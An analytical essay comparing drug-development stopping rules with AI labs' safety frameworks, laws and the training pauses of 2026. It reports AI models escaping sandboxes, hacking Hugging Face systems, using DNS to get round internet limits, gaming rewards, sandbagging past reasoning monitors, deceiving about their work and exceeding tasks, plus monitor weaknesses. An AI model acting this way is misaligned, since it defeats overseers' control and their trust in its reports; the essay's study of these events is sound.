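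Stopping treatments that work can cost a drug company more than it saves. *The Burden of the "False‐Negatives" in Clinical Development* models 100 treatments, of which 25 work. If Phase II is so strict that almost no ineffective treatments get through, 94% of those entering Phase III work, but only 10 of the 25 effective treatments pass both phases. That is no more than under the ordinary rules used for comparison, and profit is 13% lower because the stricter trials cost more. If Phase II instead lets through 20% of the ineffective treatments but misses only 5% of the effective ones, 19 of the 25 pass both phases.

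A lenient Phase II is sensible because Phase III will catch most ineffective drugs before patients can buy them. An AI lab can be similarly lenient with an early research idea, but when it decides whether to release a model, there is no later trial to catch its mistakes.

### How a separate unit loses influence

Chorus could recommend a drug but couldn't make Lilly's main research organisation develop it. When Longman wrote, that organisation had accepted only two Chorus drugs for full development. It turned down a cognition drug that had reached proof of concept because the evidence was not strong enough to justify large trials. That decision may well have been right, but the staff who received a successful drug also had to do all the work Chorus had postponed, on a project they had not chosen.

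Some of them may also have worried about their jobs. If 24 people could do work that usually took many times that number, Lilly might conclude that its research organisation was too large. Armstrong dismissed this idea and said that Chorus would add to the organisation's capacity. Longman noticed that Chorus had room for only ten drugs and no plans to grow, which implied that it did not expect Lilly to supply many more. A unit that depends on other teams for its projects can lose influence without anyone deciding to close it.

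Chorus looked for work elsewhere and agreed to test drugs found by Versant, a venture capital firm, which would pay for the tests. Bodick and Clayman had also discussed turning Chorus into a separate company, but Lilly's chief executive and other senior managers rejected the plan, partly because they hoped Chorus would change how the rest of Lilly worked. The two founders later left to start their own company with Versant's backing, according to Citeline's *Flexion*.

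Roche tried fast proof-of-concept trials in California in the late 1990s and gave them up, and Wyeth studied Chorus but chose a different approach. Chorus has lasted a long time for an experiment of this kind. After 21 years, an Eli Lilly job advertisement describes it as the flagship of a unit that offers research and development services to outside biotechnology companies. Serving other companies differs from the original hope that Chorus would change Lilly.

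### Companies with only one drug

Building a company around a single drug separates the project even more completely. No other department can deprive the project of resources or ignore its results, and the company can't hide a failure in a large budget. Its investors usually provide money in stages, so the managers must regularly persuade outsiders to keep funding the drug. A venture capital fund that owns shares in ten such companies can refuse more money to one and give it to another. In principle, the fund does the job of a drug company's review committee without having worked on any of the drugs.

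The people inside the company have much less reason to stop. Suppose it has $40 million left, and the next trial would use all of it for a 5% chance of earning $500 million. The expected earnings are $25 million, so the company should return the money to its investors. But if it did, the managers would lose their jobs at once, while running the trial would keep them employed for another two years and might make them rich. A manager at a large company can end a project and move to the next one.

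Investors don't fully correct for this, because they may gain from an early success that doesn't last. Longman notes that a drug's price jumps once it reaches proof of concept, and many of Versant's companies were built to profit from that jump. If the drug fails in Phase III, the buyer bears most of the loss. A careful buyer will check the evidence, but that evidence comes from trials the seller chose to run.

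In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) tested whether small companies hold on to weak drugs. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, and compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. The younger companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were worse and fewer of their drugs won approval. The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash, which could continue without asking investors for more. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug.

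Inexperience could explain part of the difference. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira (2003), in *Productivity in Pharmaceutical Biotechnology R&D*, studied more than 900 companies and found that the more experienced ones did considerably better in the later, more complex trials. But inexperience alone doesn't explain why young companies with more cash showed the pattern more strongly. Staged funding therefore seems to be an important part of the case for single-drug companies, and it works only while the company needs the next payment.

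## Stopping rules written in advance and later revised

A stopping rule is a condition, written before the evidence is available, under which a project must stop or pause. It should reduce the influence of both sunk costs and advocacy, because its writers have not yet spent the money or seen a result they want to defend. A team that decides in January how well its drug must work can't set the threshold just below the result it gets in December.

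AI labs write their own stopping rules, which is a weakness because whoever writes a rule can usually rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. In the experiment with the failing truck valve, executives followed a rule set for them more closely than one they had written themselves.

### A go, a stop and a grey zone

Before a Phase II trial, a drug company can put numbers on the smallest benefit that would make the drug worth having and on the benefit it hopes for. Statisticians at AstraZeneca published a method of this kind in 2016.

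Suppose a company is testing a painkiller on 100 patients, half of whom receive a placebo. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 100. The company decides that the drug must reduce pain by at least 8 points more than the placebo, and hopes for 15. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 5. The company might then adopt these rules:

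go if result − 0.84 × 5 > 8, which means a result above 12.2

stop if result + 1.28 × 5 < 15, which means a result below 8.6

The first rule requires the company to be about 80% confident that the drug beats the minimum. The second stops development if the drug has less than about a 10% chance of reaching the target. Results between 8.6 and 12.2 fall into a grey zone. The company can work out in advance how often each outcome will occur.

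| True benefit of the drug | Go | Grey zone | Stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | under 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 8 points (minimum) | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 15 points (target) | 71% | 19% | 10% |

The grey zone exists because 100 patients can't settle every case, but it also gives a champion the most room to argue. If the committee approves every grey result, the effective threshold falls from 12.2 to 8.6, and a drug with only the minimum benefit goes ahead 45% of the time instead of 20%. The company should therefore also write down what will decide a grey result, such as a biomarker reading or a second trial of a stated size.

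Now suppose the result is 11, and the team proposes lowering the minimum from 8 points to 6 because a competitor's drug has just failed. The result needed for a go decision drops to 10.2, and the drug passes. The argument may be sound, since a modest painkiller is worth more when patients have fewer alternatives. But the committee should ask whether the team would have proposed the change if the result had been 14, when the drug would have passed anyway.

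Biogen faced this problem with aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two Phase III trials because an interim analysis, using criteria set in advance, predicted that they would fail. In October it announced that a larger dataset showed a benefit in one trial but not the other, and that it would apply for approval. Biogen had a good reason to look again, because the interim analysis had left out results that arrived later, but it also had a great deal of money at stake. The FDA's outside advisers found the evidence unconvincing, but the agency approved the drug in 2021, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. Still, Biogen had to show people outside the company both the original rule and the data behind its change of mind.

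### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it became able to build them before it could meet those requirements.

The original 2023 promise already allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and Anthropic's own model would add little to the danger.

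In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's argument that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections could result in "a world that is less safe". Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

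Anthropic's argument depends on two quantities. Let a be the risk that the lab's own work adds, and b the extra risk that arises because less careful developers move ahead when it stops. Then

change in total risk from a lone pause = b − a

If the lab's work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its absence would add 1, pausing makes the world safer. If its work adds only half a point, pausing makes the world more dangerous. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a lab that wants to continue has a commercial reason to believe that its work adds little risk and its absence would add a lot. Every competitor can make the same argument about itself, and if they all accept it, they all continue.

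Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost". They were criticising the whole industry, as the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but the institute points out that neither has promised to move first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

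The critics are right that competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are pressing ahead, so an exception for that case removes much of its value. Anthropic's best answer is that it had hoped other labs and governments would adopt similar rules, and they mostly didn't. That change in circumstances justifies reconsidering the promise, but it doesn't show that a is smaller than b.

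Anthropic also changed the kind of evidence it relies on. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes a shift from predefined levels towards written arguments that a model is safe. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It acknowledges that it has become harder to rule out confidently that a model has crossed some thresholds, and that its assessments are more subjective than it would like.

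If a test can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a reasoned argument may be a more honest basis for a decision than a pass mark. But relying on argument also makes it easier for a skilled advocate to get the decision they want. Anthropic has added some protection against this. According to Samadi, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a stronger role in requesting outside reviews and approving the reviewers.

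### OpenAI's two texts

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. These are the main differences that affect stopping.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the Critical level | Development continues only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High or below | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
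| Critical hacking ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plans and carries out novel attacks on its own | Does the same in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out novel attacks on its own |
| Testing during training | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles, or after a major advance in methods | At a suitable point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
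| Less careful competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under stated conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted, and when available and feasible |

Some changes tightened or improved the rules. The 2025 definition of Critical hacking ability is easier to meet, so it would stop a model sooner. This makes sense because a model that can break into many critical systems is dangerous even if some software defeats it. OpenAI also stopped measuring safeguards by rerunning the ability tests on the protected model, a method it now calls flawed. Assessing each safeguard separately is a better method, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests will score badly on a hacking test even though an attacker who gets round the refusals would have its full ability.

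Other changes gave OpenAI more discretion. In an example in the 2023 framework, staff forecast that a model will reach Critical hacking ability within six months, when its training finishes, and OpenAI stops training until the safeguards are ready. The 2025 version has no such example and calls for a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, though it still requires extra safeguards for models forecast to reach it. It also lifts the halt once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards, a weaker condition than having them working. That difference matters only if the passage is read without a separate one that requires adequate safeguards during development.

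OpenAI's clause on competitors is narrower than Anthropic's change. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If the competitor's safeguards are weak enough, OpenAI can weaken its own and still meet the last condition.

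*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to models acting inside the company against their developers' wishes. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" can mean a one-in-ten chance of failure or one in a million, and leadership decides which is enough.

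### Overriding a rule and rewriting it

Both versions let OpenAI's leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, even on a Critical model, unless the board reverses the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people a rule is meant to restrain can either override the group's advice or approve a new rule. An override leaves the old text in place, and anyone who learns of the decision can see that the company departed from the group's advice, whereas rewriting the rule makes the same decision compliant.

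The 2023 version usefully guarded against this by requiring anyone proposing a change to submit the evidence for and against it. Under the 2025 version, the advisory group only has to review the proposal and make a recommendation. The 2023 version also let the board receive documentation without having to ask, whereas the 2025 version gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports.

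It is also less clear who is responsible for the framework. In 2023 the preparedness team was, and it sent a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The 2025 text describes no such team or monthly report. Constantin reports that OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team still exists.

OpenAI announced the next rewrite on August 18, 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, and that the new measures were part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wants the new framework to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security throughout training and deployment, and plans to involve outside organisations.

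This was later than planned. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it applied that text to Astra, its first Critical model. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The delay helped in one way, because OpenAI had to judge Astra by a rule it had written before the model existed. But the 2025 framework describes the safeguards for High models in detail and leaves those for Critical models largely unspecified, so OpenAI had to decide what counted as adequate protection while it was waiting to release the model.

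### Telling learning from convenience

A company that never revised its rules would be ignoring what it learned. METR found that the early frameworks expressly allowed for updates as developers came to understand the risks better. But honest revisions and convenient ones tend to happen at the same time, because people learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it. That is also when keeping the threshold could mean delaying or halting a release.

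The timing of a change is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't prove bad faith. It helps to know whether the old rule would have blocked the pending decision and whether the new rule is looser or stricter.

| Revision | Decision close at hand | Direction | Would the old rule have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release of o3, a day later | Mixed | Probably not |
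| Anthropic, May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Looser on theft by insiders | Possibly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mythos, announced about six weeks later | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Unclear |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Release of Astra | Stricter, as described | It delayed the model |

The May 2025 change is the most suspicious of the four. Anthropic was about to release its first model under its third safety level, which required strong protection against theft of the model's weights. A week before that requirement would first apply, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Such insiders are very hard to stop, and the original standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic had had more than a year and a half to find that out.

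The case against OpenAI's 2025 revision is much weaker, despite the timing. The company rated o3 below High in all three categories it tracked, so it could release o3 without softening its treatment of Critical models.

The February 2026 change is harder to judge. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system, and Anthropic had probably begun building it before the policy changed, but the old policy had no formal threshold for hacking that would have required a pause. Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached other thresholds, which suggests that the old policy was becoming more demanding, but no public evidence shows that it was about to stop a model.

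Four revisions with mixed contents are too few to show a pattern, but a longer record would make such judgements easier. If a company revises its rules only because it has learned something, outsiders should not be able to predict whether the next change will tighten or relax them. A long series of revisions that always relaxed whichever rule was about to apply would be hard to explain as learning, unless the company had deliberately started with strict rules that it expected to ease.

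Approval of a change also matters, but only if the approver doesn't need the release. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, where leadership decides and the board may step in afterwards. But a board is responsible for the company's commercial survival as well as its safety. A company could remove much of the doubt by keeping the old rule for any model already in training and applying the new one only to later models.

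### What the law adds

Until recently, a lab that broke its own safety rules risked only embarrassment. Laws in the European Union and California have changed that, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2, 2025. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published that July, sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office, and record any later changes and the reasons for them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

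California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

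New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, imposes similar duties. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. At annual revenue of $20 billion, OpenAI earns $1 million in less than half an hour, while the European fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. In the earlier example of a finished model, releasing immediately was worth 64 more to the lab than waiting for stronger safeguards. If those figures are in millions of dollars, a $1 million fine would not change the decision even if it were certain, but the European fine would if the lab thought it had more than about an 11% chance of paying it.

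None of these laws stops a company from weakening its own framework. SB 53 gives it a reason to promise less, because it can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but would be hard to fine for failing to meet a vague one. The EU has more scope to object, because the Commission can judge whether a developer has done enough to meet the Act's own requirements, but the developer still chooses most of the thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the European code and SB 53, notes that the code does not prescribe the risk levels it uses as examples. METR adds that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

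OpenAI, for example, complies with both laws through its Frontier Governance Framework. That document describes the top level of hacking ability in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but only the Preparedness Framework contains the instruction to halt development. A court might still give that promise some weight, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. But a prosecutor would have a much simpler case if the promise were in the document that the law requires OpenAI to follow.

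SB 53 may do more by protecting staff. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a manager able to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules meet part of what OpenAI staff asked for in their 2024 letter, but outside testers and contractors do not count as employees. Because failing to follow the published framework is a violation, a safety tester who sees managers ignore it can now report them to the attorney general. If the managers change the framework first and publish their reasons, the tester may have no violation to report.

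## Training pauses and withheld models in 2026

The pressures described so far suggest that an AI lab will rarely halt a capable model voluntarily. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also questioned whether the labs would really slow down or let their financial ambitions override their safety concerns. The events of 2026 are the best test of this so far. Between April and September, Anthropic and OpenAI halted work or withheld a model at least seven times without a government order, citing safety.

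| Lab | What it stopped | When, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Announced April 7; a public model with stronger safeguards followed nine weeks later |
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | April, for about a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the Hugging Face breach in July, for two weeks |
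| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | After incidents it reported on July 30, for several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Announced September 25; training resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; confirmed September 28 |

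The list excludes the June suspension of Fable 5 because the Commerce Department ordered it. Anthropic complied but argued that the weaknesses involved were minor and that other public models could find them too. Without the order, Anthropic would presumably have kept the model on sale.

### Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built its most capable model yet, Claude Mythos Preview, and would not release it to the public. SiliconANGLE's opinion piece *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of software flaws in a few weeks of testing, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In the meantime, it gave the model to about 50 technology and infrastructure organisations through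 Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason. MediaPost reported that a leaked draft of its announcement described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. A lab short of computing power might prefer to offer such a model to only a few customers anyway.

Anthropic's next releases support the safety explanation. On June 9 (Willison, 2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5 to selected partners without them. If cost had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would have had little reason to divide its customers this way. Its decision matches one option in the earlier example of a finished model, releasing later with stronger safeguards, which was best overall but not best for the lab.

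Anthropic had also intervened earlier, during training. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in the code it wrote, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff went back to a version saved before this behaviour appeared, changed the tasks and resumed training.

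By April the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, some because the model could cheat and others because they were broken or wrongly set up, and reinstated them only after repairing them. Training did not stop altogether, but both decisions came months before that summer's public incidents, so labs can sometimes interrupt work without a scandal forcing them to.

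### From the Hugging Face breach to the release of Astra

OpenAI's first halt of the summer followed an accident in July. While taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, its models used an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also found ways to communicate between environments that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the models were pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

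OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for release. In a separate incident that month, an internal OpenAI model kept looking for ways around a restriction instead of stopping, as earlier models had done. OpenAI took the model offline while it built new safeguards, and thezvi, a blogger who follows the labs closely, praised the company for doing so.

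The next halt concerned Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

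This is the clearest case of a written rule affecting a decision. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. In the terms of the Challenger case, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to continue. However, the rule did not stop all work on Astra. On August 18, OpenAI reported that some training and testing already met the new requirements and was continuing, while much of the rest was on hold.

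The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI used smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, then restarted the large one on August 28. OpenAI describes the larger runs it held back as training for future versions of Astra, so the delay mainly affected those versions.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

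Much of the published case for releasing Astra was a comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

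OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged one contrary result: Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of wrongdoing, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

That makes the other scores harder to interpret. A model that never attacks a tempting target may be better behaved, or it may recognise the test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its intentions in this way, and it had to instruct the model to evade the monitors. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The company would have done better to publish that caution before the release.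 The evidence at the time of the release decision was mixed, because Astra behaved better on most tests but its behaviour was harder to check. This is not enough to call the release a false go.

### The second pause

The next incident was less serious, but OpenAI responded more broadly. On September 20, a model in training on a search task failed to reach a search engine directly. It then used DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, to get around its internet restrictions and contact a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and human reviewers began reviewing it three minutes later, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. Yet the run went on for about two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended it but failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After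 a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

Stopping the training run took about five times as long as the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to dismiss such an alarm. Because only one run was at stake and no launch depended on it, sunk costs and ambition probably explain little of the delay. A lab that is willing to stop a run may still lack a working switch, or its staff may not know they are allowed to use it.

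On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the pause also covered testing the models and using them with tools, making it wider than the August pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. In one case, the models took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

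OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The intention is sensible, but the rule is weak because OpenAI wants to resume and also decides when it is confident. Anthropic had been somewhat stricter in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to product work.

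OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause, but did not disclose this until October 23. In the meantime, it had barred internet access during frontier training and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it has repaired. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

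These discoveries show that the second pause produced improvements, but they also cast doubt on the first. In August OpenAI had begun requiring network controls under which no single failure would let a model reach the internet. On September 20, just over three weeks after the large run restarted, one weak filter was enough to let a model do so. OpenAI may have resumed some work before meeting its own standard everywhere.

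### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. On September 28, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that the company had dropped the launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises her reasons. The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough and showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission.

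OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 at working without human help. That was probably its main selling point, but it also made the faults more dangerous, because a person who leaves a model to work alone for hours depends on its report of what it did. OpenAI gave up a model that was apparently more capable than the one it was selling, whereas Meta's Behemoth was a weak product. OpenAI's decision is therefore the best single piece of evidence against the claim that labs cannot halt models.

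By mid-November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It is much less clear how that model passed than why GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI published a general account of its protections on November 18, but such an account can't show how a particular model performed. The most useful evidence would be both models' results on the same tests of deception and of staying within an assigned task.

It would also help to know where GPT-6.2 came from. If OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 and gave it a new number, the cancellation was closer to a delay of a few weeks. The release gate would still have worked, since its purpose is to have models repaired before release, but the cancellation would be weaker evidence that the lab could write off a finished model.

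### Anthropic's claim that it needed no pause

While OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in its 186-page risk report, published on August 14. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later and noted the reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public.

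On August 31, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It had reported on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4. In response, Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its internal hacking tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

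If that pause began soon after the incidents, it was probably under way when Anthropic said that no pause was necessary. The statement and the pause are compatible, because a company can stop the riskiest tasks without stopping work on a model. But readers of the statement would hardly have guessed that there was a partial pause. OpenAI's pause was also partial, so the companies were behaving more alike in August than their public positions suggested.

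Anthropic had a reasonable technical case for stopping only some of its training. It suspected that models learn reckless behaviour largely from flawed training tasks, especially ones they can pass by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

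If flawed tasks cause most of the harm, removing them is better than pausing all training for two weeks and restarting with the same tasks. The experiment shows that such tasks can cause this behaviour, but not that they caused the July incidents, and Anthropic does not claim they were the only cause. It also admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in training too long. Safeguards that depend on people heeding warnings are a weak basis for predicting that no pause will be needed.

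### Why it was possible to stop

The public incidents evidently affected what the labs did. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and its disclosure of the breach led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three cases it reported on July 30. Fortune (2026) also reported OpenAI's denial that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the breach. That may be true, since the Astra results would have required some of them anyway, but the breach very likely affected the timing. An incident also makes it easier for testers to warn colleagues that a model might escape, because they no longer have to persuade them that this can happen.

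Staff gave the companies another reason to act. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers. A lab can't easily replace researchers, so it has more commercial reason to heed their objections than an ordinary tester's warning.

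Government pressure was weaker. Lawmakers introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to Rep. Lieu's office, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra. Outside evaluators had more direct influence because they could examine what had gone wrong. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let models avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions.

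Comparing GPT-6.1 with an earlier model probably made OpenAI's decision easier. Nobody can say exactly how much deception is too much, but it is much easier to show that a new model deceives people more than the one already on sale. OpenAI had just published comparisons between GPT-6 Astra and Sol, and the phrase "higher levels of deception" suggests that it compared GPT-6.1 with a predecessor too.

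But a relative standard has two weaknesses. A new model can pass because the last one was bad, and Sol's 56% was not hard to beat. A decline also blocks a release only if it is on a measure that managers care about. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than Sol.

The last advantage was commercial. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, it had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month and had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. In the earlier example of a finished model, releasing at once was worth 240 to the lab (300 in earnings, less 20 for the launch and 40 for its share of the expected harm). Now suppose the lab already sells a safer model that would bring in 250 of those 300 if the new one never appeared. The release adds only 50, and

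50 − 20 − 40 = −10

The lab should cancel the new model even if it cares only about its own money. But if a competitor then launches something better, and the old model would bring in only 100, releasing the new one adds 200 and is worth 140, so the lab would go ahead even though the model is just as dangerous.

OpenAI was in a comfortable position in September, because it considered GPT-6 Astra better than Anthropic's most advanced models. It also releases models so often that GPT-6.1 might have been its best product for only a month or two. The cancellation shows that OpenAI can give up a model when it has a good one to sell, but is weak evidence of what it would do if it were behind.

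OpenAI's decision in August to delay Astra is more informative in this respect. OpenAI delayed the model even though it had only Sol to sell, was trying to catch up with Anthropic and, like Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public. This was the more expensive decision but also the less drastic one, because OpenAI only postponed the model for weeks.

### How much the halts prove

Every halt in training was short or partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses found by METR and Redwood that affected its production safeguards, but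 the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

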